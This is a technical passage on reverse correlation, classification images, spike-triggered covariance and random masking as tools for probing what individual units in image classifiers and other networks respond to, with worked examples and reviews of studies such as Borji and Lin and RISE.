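$$\mathbf{C} = (\bar{\mathbf{n}}_{AA}+\bar{\mathbf{n}}_{BA})-(\bar{\mathbf{n}}_{AB}+\bar{\mathbf{n}}_{BB}).$$

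The researcher includes only the noise in these averages. If the researcher averaged the whole image, signal A would show up in the map even if the observer had used only one corner of it, because the observer often answers "A" when signal A is present.

All four averages count equally, however few trials each contains. This gives each wrong answer more influence than each right one, which makes sense because noise must favor the wrong answer unusually strongly to overturn a signal. Pooling all the "A" trials and all the "B" trials instead would still give a multiple of the template, but a less precise one. For an unbiased observer, pooling loses a quarter of the signal-to-noise ratio at 75% correct and about four fifths at 95% correct.

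If the noise in neighbouring pixels is correlated, the averages give a blurred version of the template. Multiplying each noise pattern by the inverse of the noise's covariance matrix before averaging corrects this, as in *Observer efficiency in free-localization tasks with correlated noise*.

### An example with four pixels

For example, an observer with no internal noise might apply the template $(2, 1, 0, -1)$ to an image of four pixels. Signal A makes the first pixel brighter by 1, and signal B makes it darker by 1. The observer answers "A" when $d$ is above zero. Only the first pixel contains information about the signal, so it would be sensible to ignore the others, but this observer also uses the second and fourth.

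| Signal | Noise | $d$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, −1, 0) | 4 | A |
| A | (0, 1, 1, −1) | 4 | A |
| A | (−2, 0, 0, 1) | −3 | B |
| A | (−1, −1, 1, 0) | −1 | B |
| B | (2, 0, 1, −1) | 3 | A |
| B | (1, 1, −1, 0) | 1 | A |
| B | (−1, 0, 0, 1) | −5 | B |
| B | (0, −1, 0, 0) | −3 | B |

The four averages are

$$\begin{aligned}
\bar{\mathbf{n}}_{AA} &= (0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0,\ -0.5) & \bar{\mathbf{n}}_{AB} &= (-1.5,\ -0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0.5)\\
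\bar{\mathbf{n}}_{BA} &= (1.5,\ 0.5,\ 0,\ -0.5) & \bar{\mathbf{n}}_{BB} &= (-0.5,\ -0.5,\ 0,\ 0.5)
\end{aligned}$$

and the formula gives $\mathbf{C} = (4,\ 2,\ -0.5,\ -2)$, which is nearly twice the template. The map reveals the two pixels that the observer should have ignored. The −0.5 in third place is an accident of the noise and would shrink with more trials. Eight trials picked at random would usually give a much rougher result than these.

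### How many trials it takes

Murray, Bennett and Sekuler measure the quality of a classification image by its signal-to-noise ratio. This is the squared length of the map one would expect on average, divided by the variance of the error in a single pixel. For an unbiased observer who sees both signals equally often over $N$ trials and answers correctly with probability $p$, it comes to

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{N\,\phi(z)^2}{p\,(1-p)\,(1+\alpha^2)},$$

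where $\alpha$ compares the internal noise with the variation in $d$ that the external noise causes. If the two are equal, $\alpha = 1$ and the observer needs twice as many trials as one with no internal noise.

A network without internal noise has $\alpha = 0$. If the signals are so faint that its answers are near chance, $p = 0.5$, $z = 0$ and the ratio is about $0.64N$. The ratio falls to $0.54N$ at 75% correct and to $0.07N$ at 99% correct, because the noise hardly affects the answers of an observer who is nearly always right. The experimenter should therefore keep the signals weak.

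The ratio is a total for the whole map, so it is divided among all the pixels in the template. Many image classifiers take colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, which makes 150,528 values. If the template is spread over all of them, reaching an average ratio of one per value takes about $150{,}528/0.64$, or roughly 236,000 trials. With that many trials, error still makes up half of the map's squared length, and the map's correlation with the true template is only about 0.71. Raising the correlation to 0.95 takes about ten times as many trials.

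A graphics processor can run a small classifier on 236,000 images within minutes, but no person could sit through that many. Experimenters working with people therefore use noise with far fewer values, which also helps with networks. With a 28 by 28 grid of grey squares, the noise has only 784 values, and about 12,000 trials give a correlation of 0.95. However, the map then describes only the response to coarse grey patterns, and any fine stripes in the template that cancel out within a square don't appear in it. Schwartz and colleagues point out that noise without colour can't be used to predict a cell's response to colour.

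A template confined to a few pixels is easier to find. If it occupies 1% of the 150,528 values, the same 236,000 trials give those values an average ratio of 100. A statistical test is then needed to decide which bright spots in a map are real, because with so many values some will stand out by chance.

### Using the activation instead of a choice

A yes-or-no answer contains at most one bit of information. A researcher studying a network can usually record the activation, which also shows how strongly the unit responded. The simplest way to estimate the template is to subtract the average activation from each recorded activation, multiply each noise pattern by the result, and average the products. Spike-triggered averaging is very similar, because a moment with three spikes counts three times.

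For a linear unit, this raises the signal-to-noise ratio from $0.64N$ to about $N$. Solving for the weights directly does much better. Each run gives one equation, $a = \mathbf{k}\cdot\mathbf{n} + b$, so 150,529 runs determine the 150,528 weights and the baseline $b$ exactly. The four-pixel template above would need five runs. Choices can't determine the weights exactly, because each one shows only whether $d$ was above or below the criterion. They also leave the overall size of the template unknown, since doubling every weight and the criterion would produce the same choices.

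Few units in the middle of a network are close to linear, so the equations won't have an exact solution. Rectification adds to the problem because a rarely active unit, such as GoogLeNet's curve unit 3b:379, would probably output zero for most noise patterns.

A linear filter is often useful even when the cell's response is not linear. In the linear-nonlinear model, a cell computes a filter output $\mathbf{k}\cdot\mathbf{n}$, then applies a curve to it, such as a threshold or a levelling-off at high values. The spike-triggered average recovers the direction of $\mathbf{k}$ for almost any such curve, and the researcher can estimate the curve afterwards. Schwartz and colleagues do this by finding, for each filter output, the proportion of stimuli that led to a spike.

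For a network unit, a plot of activation against $\mathbf{k}\cdot\mathbf{n}$ is enough, and it also tests the model. Scatter around the curve may be response noise in a nerve cell, but a deterministic network has no response noise. If two noise patterns with the same filter output produce different activations, either the unit's activation depends on something besides that output or the estimate of the filter is still poor.

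### The link to gradients

When a network is available to inspect, there is an obvious alternative to all this: compute the gradient, which says how the activation changes with each pixel. The two are closely related. Let $f(\mathbf{x})$ be a unit's activation on image $\mathbf{x}$, and add white Gaussian noise $\mathbf{n}$ to the image. Then

$$E[\mathbf{n}\,f(\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{n})] = \sigma^2\,E[\nabla f(\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{n})].$$

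This is Stein's lemma. The left side is the average of noise times response, which reverse correlation estimates. The right side is the noise variance times the average gradient over the noisy images.

The proof for one pixel takes a few lines. The bell curve $p(n)$ has the slope $p'(n) = -n\,p(n)/\sigma^2$, so $n\,p(n) = -\sigma^2 p'(n)$. Integrating by parts gives

$$\int n\,f(x+n)\,p(n)\,dn = -\sigma^2\!\int f(x+n)\,p'(n)\,dn = \sigma^2\!\int f'(x+n)\,p(n)\,dn,$$

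because the bell curve vanishes far from zero. With many independent pixels, the same steps apply to each in turn. The function may have kinks, as rectified units do, provided it doesn't jump or grow too fast.

The gradient of a linear unit is $\mathbf{k}$ at every image, so a single gradient gives the template and noise adds nothing. For other units, a gradient describes only infinitesimal changes to one image. On the curve unit's response map, the gradient at one arc could reflect the side of one of the narrow bands. Averaging over noise gives the slope over a wider neighbourhood, whose size depends on $\sigma$.

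A gradient can also miss a response. For example, a unit that outputs $\max(0,\ \mathbf{k}\cdot\mathbf{x}-1)$, where $\mathbf{k}$ has length one, is inactive on a blank image, so its gradient there is zero. Noise with unit variance takes the unit past its threshold on about 16% of trials, so the average gradient is about $0.16\,\mathbf{k}$, which recovers the template up to scale.

Moving the gradient outside the average extends the lemma to choices. The right side becomes $\sigma^2\,\nabla E[f(\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{n})]$. A choice coded as 1 or 0 has no useful gradient, but its probability under noise changes smoothly with the image. The classification image is a multiple of the gradient of this probability, so the method works on people, cells and commercial models that return only an answer.

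If gradients are available, averaging them over noisy copies of the image takes much less computation than reverse correlation, because each gradient contains a value for every pixel, while each activation is a single number. Machine learning researchers call this averaging method SmoothGrad. Reverse correlation is mainly worth the extra computation on a network when gradients are unavailable, or when the researcher wants to run the same experiment on a network and on people.

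The recovered map depends on the starting image and the strength of the noise. A map made by adding noise to a blank image describes how the unit's response changes with pixel values near that image. A unit that responds only when most of a dog is visible may not respond to any of these noisy images.

### Units whose average is zero

Some cells in the visual cortex respond equally to a pattern and its negative, with light and dark swapped. Suppose a unit computes the square of its filter output:

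$$r = (\mathbf{k}\cdot\mathbf{n})^2$$

If a unit squares its filter's output, each noise pattern $\mathbf{n}$ produces the same response as $-\mathbf{n}$, and the two cancel in the average. The map is blank however many trials the experimenter runs, even though one filter completely determines the response. Stein's lemma gives the same result, because the slope of a square is positive on one side of zero and equally negative on the other, so the average slope is zero.

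The variance of the noise still reveals the filter. Strong responses come from patterns with a large component along $\mathbf{k}$, whether positive or negative, so the triggering patterns are more spread out in that direction than noise in general. Samengo and Gollisch (2012), in *Spike-triggered covariance*, describe the method as a search for such differences in variance. For a unit with graded responses and a zero average, the corresponding matrix is

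$$M = \frac{E[r\,\mathbf{n}\mathbf{n}^{\top}]}{E[r]}.$$

The variance of the triggering patterns along any unit vector $\mathbf{u}$ is $\mathbf{u}^{\top}M\mathbf{u}$. The eigenvectors of $M$ are the directions to examine, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its eigenvector.

Let the noise have unit variance and $\mathbf{k}$ have length one, and write $u = \mathbf{k}\cdot\mathbf{n}$. The variance along the filter is $E[u^4]/E[u^2]$, which equals 3 because $u$ is a standard Gaussian variable, with $E[u^4] = 3$ and $E[u^2] = 1$. In any direction perpendicular to the filter, the noise is independent of the response and keeps its variance of 1. One eigenvalue is therefore 3 and the rest are 1, and the eigenvector with eigenvalue 3 is the filter, up to its sign.

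If a unit adds the squared outputs of two filters, the eigenvalues for both filters are 2. Such a unit is the standard energy model of the cortical cells just described. Schwartz and colleagues simulated one with 48 stimulus values and 50,000 random stimuli, which produced 4,298 spikes. The spike-triggered average had no visible structure, but two eigenvalues were well above the rest, and their eigenvectors spanned the same space as the two filters.

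Eigenvalues below 1 point to suppression. Another of their simulations divided the response to one filter by a term that grew with the squared outputs of two others. The average showed the first filter, and the eigenvectors with the two lowest eigenvalues showed the other two. This took 250,000 stimuli and 30,444 spikes. To decide which eigenvalues differ from chance, Schwartz and colleagues repeatedly shift the spikes in time relative to the stimuli and compare the resulting eigenvalues with the originals.

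A network unit recorded before rectification can have negative activations, which make $M$ hard to read as a variance. A second version of Stein's lemma avoids the problem:

$$E[f(\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{n})\,(\mathbf{n}\mathbf{n}^{\top}-\sigma^2 I)] = \sigma^4\,E[\nabla^2 f(\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{n})]$$

The average of noise times response measures the average slope, and this matrix measures the average curvature. Both hold whether or not the activations are positive.

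The method needs a lot of data. The error in the angle of an estimated filter shrinks only as $\sqrt{D/N}$, where $D$ is the number of stimulus values and $N$ the number of spikes. Experiments on the visual cortex used a rule of thumb of at least 100 spikes per value, so a full colour image with about 150,000 values would need 15 million spikes. The matrix has one entry for each pair of values, which gives over 22 billion entries for the colour image and about 615,000 for a stimulus of 784 grey squares.

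### Filters that the unit doesn't have

The directions this analysis recovers need not be the filters that the unit computes. They span the same space as those filters, so the same responses could be built from them, but also from many other sets of filters. Schwartz and colleagues give an example that is a caution for anyone writing a feature explanation. They simulated a cell that applies four filters, each tuned to a different orientation, discards negative outputs, and sums the squares of the rest. The spike-triggered average was the average of the four filters, which looked like a spot with a surround. Someone who saw only that picture would say the cell detects spots and is insensitive to orientation.

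The three other directions they recovered, all at right angles to the average, completed the space, so the full analysis contains the missing information. In an artificial network, researchers can also inspect the weights, as the curve detector team did. The number of directions found is only a minimum, because some directions may affect the response too weakly to detect, and others could in principle affect it without changing the average or variance of the noise.

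### Noise with the wrong distribution

The derivation of the classification image assumed Gaussian noise. For a linear-nonlinear cell with one filter, the spike-triggered average requires only the slightly weaker condition that any two patterns of the same vector length are equally likely. Otherwise, the estimate can be wrong even with unlimited data. Schwartz and colleagues simulated a cell with one slanted filter and an S-shaped response curve. When only one stimulus value at a time differed from zero, the estimated filter tilted towards the axis for one of those values. When each value came from a flat distribution, it tilted towards a corner of the stimulus space, where several values are extreme together.

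Covariance analysis is more sensitive to the kind of noise used. With noise that was either black or white at each point, the simulated cell with two suppressive filters appeared to have four. The two false filters each had a few strong pixels and looked no less significant than the real ones. Adjusting the stimuli so that their spread was the same at every level of the first filter's output removed the false filters in this case. Schwartz and colleagues know of no general solution, however, and advise checking with Gaussian noise.

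Samengo and Gollisch explain where false filters come from. If two-value stimuli all lie on a ring, a large horizontal value forces a small vertical one, so the vertical variance changes even when a cell depends only on the horizontal value. In spaces with many dimensions, the variance changes by the same amount in every irrelevant direction, as long as all directions are equally likely. Relevant directions usually still stand out from this shared level, and Samengo and Gollisch modify the method to use this difference.

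Researchers can easily make Gaussian image noise non-Gaussian by accident, because pixel values normally have a fixed range and some software clips strong noise to fit it. They can avoid the clipping by feeding numbers directly into the network.

### Fitting the template instead of averaging

Another approach is to treat the template as the unknown in a statistical model and find the weights that best predict the answers. This is a generalized linear model, which Knoblauch and Maloney proposed for classification images. A common version is logistic regression:

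$$P(\text{``A''}) = f(\mathbf{k}\cdot\mathbf{n}+b_s), \qquad f(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

where $b_s$ is a separate baseline for each signal. Murray (2011), in *Classification images*, reviews this method alongside the weighted sums.

*Using auditory classification images for the identification of fine acoustic cues* gives two reasons to prefer it. The noise no longer has to be Gaussian, and the researcher can add assumptions about the template that reduce the number of trials needed. The first advantage depends on the model being roughly right. If $f$ has the wrong shape, or the observer uses several filters, non-Gaussian noise can still bias the fit.

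The usual assumption is that neighbouring weights are similar. The fit then minimises

$$-\sum_{\text{trials}} \log P(\text{answer}) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\text{neighbours } i,j} (k_i-k_j)^2,$$

where a larger $\lambda$ gives a smoother map. *A Psychophysical Imaging Method Evidencing Auditory Cue Extraction during Speech Perception* uses a penalty of this kind on maps of sound, with time along one axis and frequency along the other. Without it, a model with so many weights would mostly fit the accidents of the noise, matching the recorded answers closely while failing to predict new ones. An alternative is to assume that a few simple patterns make up most of the template. *A compressive sensing approach for inferring cognitive representations with reverse correlation* tests a version that writes the template as a sum of cosine waves and penalises the total size of their weights.

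Fitting a template to a deterministic network's choices requires some penalty. If the choices follow a linear rule, some template predicts every one correctly. Doubling that template makes the recorded choices more probable under the model, so without a penalty the fitted template would grow without limit. With human observers, internal noise usually prevents this.

These assumptions can also distort the estimated template. A smoothness penalty blurs the template of a unit that detects fine texture, and a preference for templates made of a few waves can make a template look more regular than it is. Choosing the $\lambda$ that best predicts trials left out of the fit reduces these distortions.

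A fitted template can also suggest new experiments. *Estimating predictive stimulus features from psychophysical data* used logistic regression on judgements of human faces and treated the resulting template as a direction in image space. A researcher can then build stimuli along that direction for the next round. The same step would turn a noise map of a network unit into a prediction that designed stimuli can test.

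### One template or several

These procedures always produce a single map, even if the observer compares the image with several templates. In *Visual noise reveals category representations*, Gold, Cohen and Shiffrin found a way to tell whether an observer uses one template or several. Their participants saw four noisy squares, two above the centre of the screen and two below. One square was slightly brighter than the rest, and participants had to say whether it was above or below the centre, regardless of whether it was on the left or the right.

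An observer might have one template for "above", with both upper squares bright. Its decision is then linear in the image. The ideal observer instead has a template for each position. It works out how well each fits the image $\mathbf{x}$, adds up the results within each category, and compares the totals:

$$\frac{\sum_{\mathbf{t}\,\in\,\text{above}} \exp\!\big(-|\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{t}|^2/2\sigma^2\big)}{\sum_{\mathbf{t}\,\in\,\text{below}} \exp\!\big(-|\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{t}|^2/2\sigma^2\big)}$$

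If the bright square is at the upper left, the template there usually contributes most to the upper sum, so noise at the upper left has more effect than noise at the upper right. The reverse is true if the square is on the right.

Gold and colleagues therefore made a separate map for each of the eight combinations of signal and answer. In 16,000 simulated trials, the observer with one template per category gave equal weight to the two upper squares wherever the signal was, while the observer with two gave about 2.5 times as much weight to the square that contained the signal as to the other. Four people did 4,000 trials each, and their combined ratio was also about 2.5. The two models predicted strongly different answers on only 135 of those trials, and people gave the answer predicted by the model with several templates on 113 of them.

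The same test would suit a network unit suspected of having several functions, like the one in GoogLeNet that responds to both cats and cars. By Stein's lemma, a map made by adding noise to one image shows the unit's average gradient near that image. A single template followed by a threshold could produce maps of different strengths around a cat and around a car, but both maps would have the same pattern. One template may therefore be enough for both if the maps are multiples of each other, but not if their patterns differ.

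In a second experiment by Gold and colleagues, people judged whether stripes were wide or narrow while the stripes leaned left or right at random. The maps changed with the direction of lean, which again ruled out a single template per category. But the results are a reason for caution about concluding more than that. The ideal model with several templates predicted individual answers only slightly better than the single-template model, and it used a much wider range of stripe widths and angles than people did.

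## Classification images and random masking applied to networks

In *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, Borji and Lin (2019) ran a million white-noise images through a convolutional network that classifies handwritten digits. The network was trained on MNIST, a standard collection of 28 by 28 pixel greyscale images of digits, and classified 99.2% of the test digits correctly.

The noise images contained no digits. Borji and Lin sorted them by the digit that the network assigned to each, then averaged each group to produce one map per digit. The maps for 0 to 7 were easy to recognise. When they gave the ten maps to the network, it classified nine correctly and labelled the map for 8 as a 2.

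Borji and Lin also tried logistic regression, which has one set of weights per digit and picks the digit with the highest total. It classified 92.46% of the test digits correctly, but its maps didn't look like digits. The maps from two other kinds of network didn't either. They suggest that convolutional networks may therefore extract features in much the same way as human vision.

Their test of the maps gives little support to this idea. They multiplied each test digit by each of the ten maps, pixel by pixel, added up the products, and chose the map with the highest total. They then did the same with two other sets of templates. Guessing would score about 10%.

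| Templates | Test digits classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Noise maps from the convolutional network | 25.8% |
| Noise maps from logistic regression | 47.6% |
| Average training image of each digit | 63.1% |
| Actual weights of the logistic regression | 83.8% |

The maps that people could read performed worst. Because the convolutional network classifies 99.2% of the test digits correctly, its maps' low accuracy also means that they reproduce the network's own answers for only about a quarter of the digits. A map can closely resemble a digit and still describe the network badly.

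The scores need some care, though. For a classifier with one set of weights $\mathbf{w}_k$ per digit, Stein's lemma gives the average Gaussian noise on trials where digit $k$ wins:

$$E[\mathbf{n}\mid k] = \frac{\sigma^2}{P_k}\sum_{j\neq k} c_{kj}\,(\mathbf{w}_k-\mathbf{w}_j)$$

Here $P_k$ is the proportion of noise images classified as $k$, and $c_{kj}$ is larger the more often $k$ and $j$ nearly tie for first place. So each map contains the weights of rival digits even with unlimited trials. The maps also tend to be larger for digits that the classifier rarely picks, because the noise has to raise such a digit's score a lot for the classifier to pick it. The convolutional network classified most of the noise as 8. Picking the highest total favours large maps, so the comparison may understate how much information the maps contain.

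On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the maps from a convolutional network were unreadable but scored 23.71%. The average training photographs scored only 28.69%, so the gap was much smaller than for the readable digit maps.

### A feature with a known answer

Borji and Lin also tested whether the method could find a feature they had planted in the training data. They put a small x-shaped patch in the top-left corner of half the 0s in the training set and labelled those images as 1s. The trained network then classified every 0 with the patch as a 1, and its noise maps contained a strong spot where the patch had been. The same thing happened with a patch on 8s labelled as 9s and with one on photographs of birds labelled as cats. Gradients averaged over the training images also showed the patch, but less clearly.

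This is better evidence than a recognisable digit, because Borji and Lin put the cause there themselves. It shows that noise maps can locate a strong, simple cause that always appears in the same place. A cause that moves around the image would be much harder to find this way.

They also applied spike-triggered averaging to single units, again with a million random patterns, and the filters they recovered matched the network's learned weights. For a first-layer unit, this match follows mathematically because the unit applies one set of weights to the pixels. A unit in a deeper layer has no such set of weights for comparison, so a filter recovered from it is harder to check, even if it looks clean.

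In the CIFAR-10 network, some units gave no usable filter because rectification set their responses to zero. Borji and Lin replaced the rectification with a smooth function that keeps negative values. This solved the problem but changed the network they were studying. They could have kept the original network by recording each unit's response before rectification.

### Noise that resembles the images

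White noise rarely contains anything like a pen stroke, so Borji and Lin also built noise from the statistics of the training images. They described each MNIST image as a sum of 960 wavelets, which are small striped patches of various sizes and orientations. They found 250 combinations of wavelets that account for 96.1% of the variation between images, and made each noise image by mixing these combinations at random.

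Maps from a million such images classified 35.5% of the MNIST test digits correctly, up from 25.8%. On CIFAR-10, the same approach lowered accuracy from 23.71% to 21.67%, even though the maps looked more like the classes. With noise from a briefly trained image generator, about 100 images were enough to produce a recognisable digit.

The last result is less impressive than it sounds because correlated noise distorts the recovered template. Noise that already contains faint digits can put digit-like strokes into the map whatever the network's actual template looks like. Running the same noise through an untrained network would show how much of the map comes from the noise.

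The method worked poorly on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, even with structured noise. Borji and Lin tested seven networks with a million noise images each. The maps from the best network, ResNet152, correctly classified 90 of 50,000 photographs (0.18%), compared with about 50 expected from guessing. ResNet152 had assigned no noise images to 564 of the classes, so those classes had no map. GoogLeNet assigned all million noise images to a single class, so there was no second group to compare them with.

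The test was rough because the noise images were 32 by 32 pixels and the networks had learned from images of 224 by 224. These networks compute a score for every class on every image, so a researcher could simply correlate the noise with the score for "goldfish" and at least get a classification image for that class, even if it never ranks first.

### Showing only parts of an image

Another way to keep stimuli close to real images is to hide random parts of a photograph. *Bubbles* (Gosselin and Schyns, 2001) introduced a method of this kind for experiments on people. The method covers a picture with a grey mask that has soft-edged round windows, called bubbles, at random places.

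*Understanding Visual Categorization from the Use of Information* (Bonnar, Schyns and Gosselin, 2001) used random masking to test 45 people on 20 photographs of faces. Each face was split into six versions, from coarse shading to fine detail. The coarsest served as a constant background. Each of the other five had its own mask, with smaller windows for finer detail. The stimulus was the sum of the background and the parts visible through the masks. One group of participants named the person, another judged the person's gender, and the third said whether the face had an expression.

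The program adjusted the number of windows to keep people at 75% correct. That took 33 windows on average for identity, 20 for gender and 15 for expression. For each location $\lambda$, the result is

$$B(\lambda) = \frac{\sum_{\text{correct trials}} W(\lambda)}{\sum_{\text{all trials}} W(\lambda)},$$

where $W(\lambda)$ is how far the mask was open there. If a location makes no difference, $B$ is about 0.75. In fine detail, people used the eyes, mouth and chin to recognise a person but only the mouth to judge expression.

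Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, brought the same kind of procedure to image classifiers. They draw a grid of 7 by 7 cells, switch each cell on or off with equal probability, enlarge the grid smoothly to cover the image, and shift it by a random amount. They multiply the image $\mathbf{x}$ by this mask $M$ and record the network's confidence $f$ in one class. After $N$ masks, the importance of location $\lambda$ is

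$$S(\lambda) = \frac{1}{N\,E[M]}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\mathbf{x}\odot M_i)\,M_i(\lambda).$$

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that a pixel's importance score is roughly the network's average output when the mask keeps that pixel. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another, far fewer than the million images in the noise experiments, because a grid of 49 cells requires far fewer estimates than hundreds of separate pixels. However, the resulting map is coarse.

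RISE needs only the network's output, but $f$ can also be the activation of a hidden unit. Petsiuk and colleagues tested RISE on a photograph of several sheep, for which the network also gave some probability to "cow". The map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep.

The RISE paper scores a map by deleting pixels in order of importance and measuring the area under the curve of the network's falling confidence. A smaller area means a better map. On ResNet50, RISE scored 0.108, against 0.123 for Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients. The test suits RISE rather well because RISE builds its maps by dimming pixels to zero, and the test also sets pixels to zero.

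### What masks measure

The difference from additive noise is easiest to see for a linear unit with weights $k_i$ and no baseline. Suppose a mask keeps each pixel independently with probability $p$. Averaging over the masks that keep pixel $i$ gives

$$S_i = k_i x_i + p\sum_{j\neq i}k_j x_j = p\,f(\mathbf{x}) + (1-p)\,k_i x_i.$$

The first term is the same everywhere, so the map shows $k_i x_i$, each pixel's contribution to the response to this image. Additive noise recovers $k_i$, the unit's sensitivity to the pixel, even where the image is blank. The mask map also depends on which value counts as "removed". A black pixel contributes nothing if zero means black, but can contribute a lot if zero means mid-grey.

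Murray and Gold (2004), in *Troubles with bubbles*, worked out the corresponding result for an observer who chooses between two signals. Apart from some blurring, the Bubbles map shows the template multiplied by the difference between the signals. The four-pixel observer in the earlier example had the template $(2,1,0,-1)$, and its signals differed by 2 in the first pixel and not at all elsewhere, so the product is $(4,0,0,0)$. Masks would show that the first pixel helps the observer answer correctly, but not that the observer also uses the second and fourth.

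Murray and Gold conclude that masks add nothing for linear observers, because a researcher who has the template and the signals can calculate the mask map. Networks aren't linear, so masks can show something that noise on a blank background misses. For a unit that responds only when most of a dog is visible, masking starts from a photograph that excites the unit and shows which regions are necessary for the response. However, masks can't separate properties that occupy the same place. For example, a mask that hides a dog's head also hides the fur on it.

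Masks can also change the behaviour they are meant to measure. Murray and Gold showed people four discs, each with a wedge cut out, and asked whether the discs outlined a fat or thin shape. In one version, the discs all faced the same way, so no square appeared between them. People in earlier experiments with additive noise had relied on the edges of a single disc, but with Bubbles all three participants used two or three discs, probably because they had to use whichever piece was visible. In the other version, the discs faced inwards and suggested a square, and experiments with additive noise had shown that people used the empty space along its sides. Bubbles cannot show this, because a window onto empty space reveals nothing.

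When part of an image is masked, the remaining fragments may excite units that the whole image would not. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background, which a classifier may label as a balloon. They use smooth masks partly to avoid adding sharp edges.

Murray and Gold propose a gentler mask that multiplies each pixel by a random number close to 1, for example with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the whole image stays visible. By Stein's lemma, correlating the response with these numbers gives each pixel's value times the average gradient at that pixel. But the gentler mask loses the main advantage of Bubbles, which is testing what happens when a whole region disappears.

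### How the noise shapes the map

The type of noise matters even when it is only added to the image. Conrey and Gold (2009), in *Pattern recognition in correlated and uncorrelated noise*, asked people to tell left-leaning stripes from right-leaning ones, and a cube from a pyramid with its top cut off. Each participant did 10,000 trials in white noise and another 10,000 in each of two kinds of low-pass noise, which varies mostly in coarse patches. The classification images differed markedly between types of noise, and Conrey and Gold think people probably changed their strategy.

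A template also predicts how well the person using it should perform. In white noise, people did slightly better than their maps predicted. In low-pass noise they did far better, and for the stripes the gap was several orders of magnitude on the efficiency scale that Conrey and Gold used. No single linear template could explain that performance, so the differences between the maps are hard to interpret, and Conrey and Gold treat them with caution.

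A researcher can check a network's map in the same way, by using it to predict the network's responses to new noise of the same type, then to another type of noise, and then to photographs. The digit maps show why all three tests are needed. They scored 25.8% on digits but might predict responses to new noise much better.

Pure noise also samples a narrower range of images than its randomness suggests. A white noise image with 150,528 values of standard deviation $\sigma$ has a length of about $388\sigma$ as a vector, which varies by only about $0.7\sigma$ between images. Any two such images are nearly at right angles to each other. A million of them therefore contain practically nothing that resembles a photograph, and a network may process them through units and connections that hardly matter for photographs. How far results on such stimuli apply to photographs is part of a wider dispute.

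Adding noise to a real image lets the researcher measure how the network responds to images near that one. Borji and Lin compared this approach with pure noise in a network that separates 1s from 7s, using about 10 million images. The map from pure noise was fainter than the one from images that were 30% digit, but it had a similar pattern, so pure noise was not badly misleading, at least in this small network. For a larger network, it would make sense to repeat the experiment with several photographs and noise strengths.

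### Noise over voices, faces and words

Random variation can also be applied to inputs other than pixels. Thoret, Andrillon and colleagues (2024), in *Sleep deprivation detected by voice analysis*, recorded 22 women reading aloud before and after two nights with at most three hours of sleep. For each woman, they trained a support vector machine, a classifier that isn't a neural network, to tell the two sets of recordings apart. The classifiers' average accuracy was 86%.

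They described each 15-second clip with 22,528 numbers for how its sound varies over time and across frequencies, then compressed these to 30. The noise varied only these 30 values, which kept the number of noise patterns between 9,800 and 20,000 per classifier. The maps linked lack of sleep to weaker speech rhythms, as in a flat voice, for some women and to stronger rhythms for others.

To test the maps' stability, Thoret and colleagues trained each classifier 50 times on different parts of the data. The maps for one woman correlated with each other at 0.91 on average. For classifiers trained on all the women together, the correlation was only 0.20, and the researchers rightly declined to interpret those maps. Stability doesn't prove that a map is right, because all 50 maps for one woman are limited to patterns that the same 30 values can express.

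In *Deeper Interpretability of Deep Networks*, Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2018) trained a network to recognise 2,000 artificial people. They then added noise to the settings of a program that draws faces, making 10,000 variations of a person's face shape and 10,000 of its texture (the colouring of the skin). The network still recognised every face with a changed shape, but changes in texture lowered its accuracy by about 55%. When they distorted the shape five times as much, which made the faces look grotesque, the network still identified the two people they tested 97% and 94% of the time.

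For each point on the face, they measured how much information its position or colour carried about the activation of the person's output unit and about the main patterns of activity in a hidden layer. The stimuli stay recognisable as faces, which is an advantage over noisy pixels. However, one setting moves many points of the face together, so a point on the jaw may carry information only because it moves with the mouth.

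Few studies between 2024 and 2026 appear to have applied reverse correlation directly to vision transformers, language models or sparse autoencoder features. Most recent studies apply the method to people. *Mmm whatcha say?* (2024) randomly varied the pitch and speed within speech recordings and asked listeners whether they had heard, for instance, "pill" or "peel". The same stimuli would suit a speech recognition model. Ueda (2025), in *Reverse correlation images and real faces*, used a network only to score how closely maps of people's face memories resembled the real faces. *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2024) applies a related method to language models, in which each new stimulus depends on the one before it, unlike in reverse correlation.

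For a unit in a language model, the noise could be a random choice of words. A researcher might write a frame such as "The ... near the ..." and fill each gap with a random singular or plural noun. The effect of putting word $v$ in gap $s$ on the activation $a$ is then

$$e(s,v) = E[a \mid \text{gap } s \text{ contains } v] - E[a],$$

which has the same form as the average output in RISE. If the unit tracks the grammatical number of the subject, plural nouns should have a consistent effect in the first gap and little or none in the second.

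This works only if the choices are independent. If the frame continued with a verb that agreed with the first noun, the noun and the verb would change together, and the averages couldn't separate their effects. Ending the text before the verb avoids this. Averages for single gaps would still miss some units, just as averages over pixel noise miss a unit that squares its filter output. For example, a unit that responds whenever one noun is singular and the other plural would show no effect of number in either gap. It would show up only in averages over pairs of nouns.

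## Position and scale: when a unit's preference changes with where and how large the stimulus is

Researchers often measure tuning curves with the stimulus at one position and size. This can mislead them, because changing a shape also changes the edges at each location. For example, a unit might respond only to a slanted line at one spot in its receptive field. A teardrop drawn at the centre, with its point towards the upper left, may have a side that runs through that spot at the right slant, while a disc does not. The unit will then respond to the teardrop but not to the disc, and the researcher may conclude that it detects points.

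Moving both shapes tests whether a unit detects points or responds to a line at one spot. A unit that detects points should still prefer the teardrop after the move, while a unit that responds to a line will prefer whichever shape now has a line at that spot.

### Shape tuning in AlexNet

Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, ran this test on AlexNet, an early convolutional image classifier. They used the shapes that Pasupathy and Connor had shown to monkeys, which were 51 simple closed outlines in up to eight rotations each, for a total of 362 images. The shapes were white on black, and the largest circle was 32 pixels across in a 227-by-227-pixel image.

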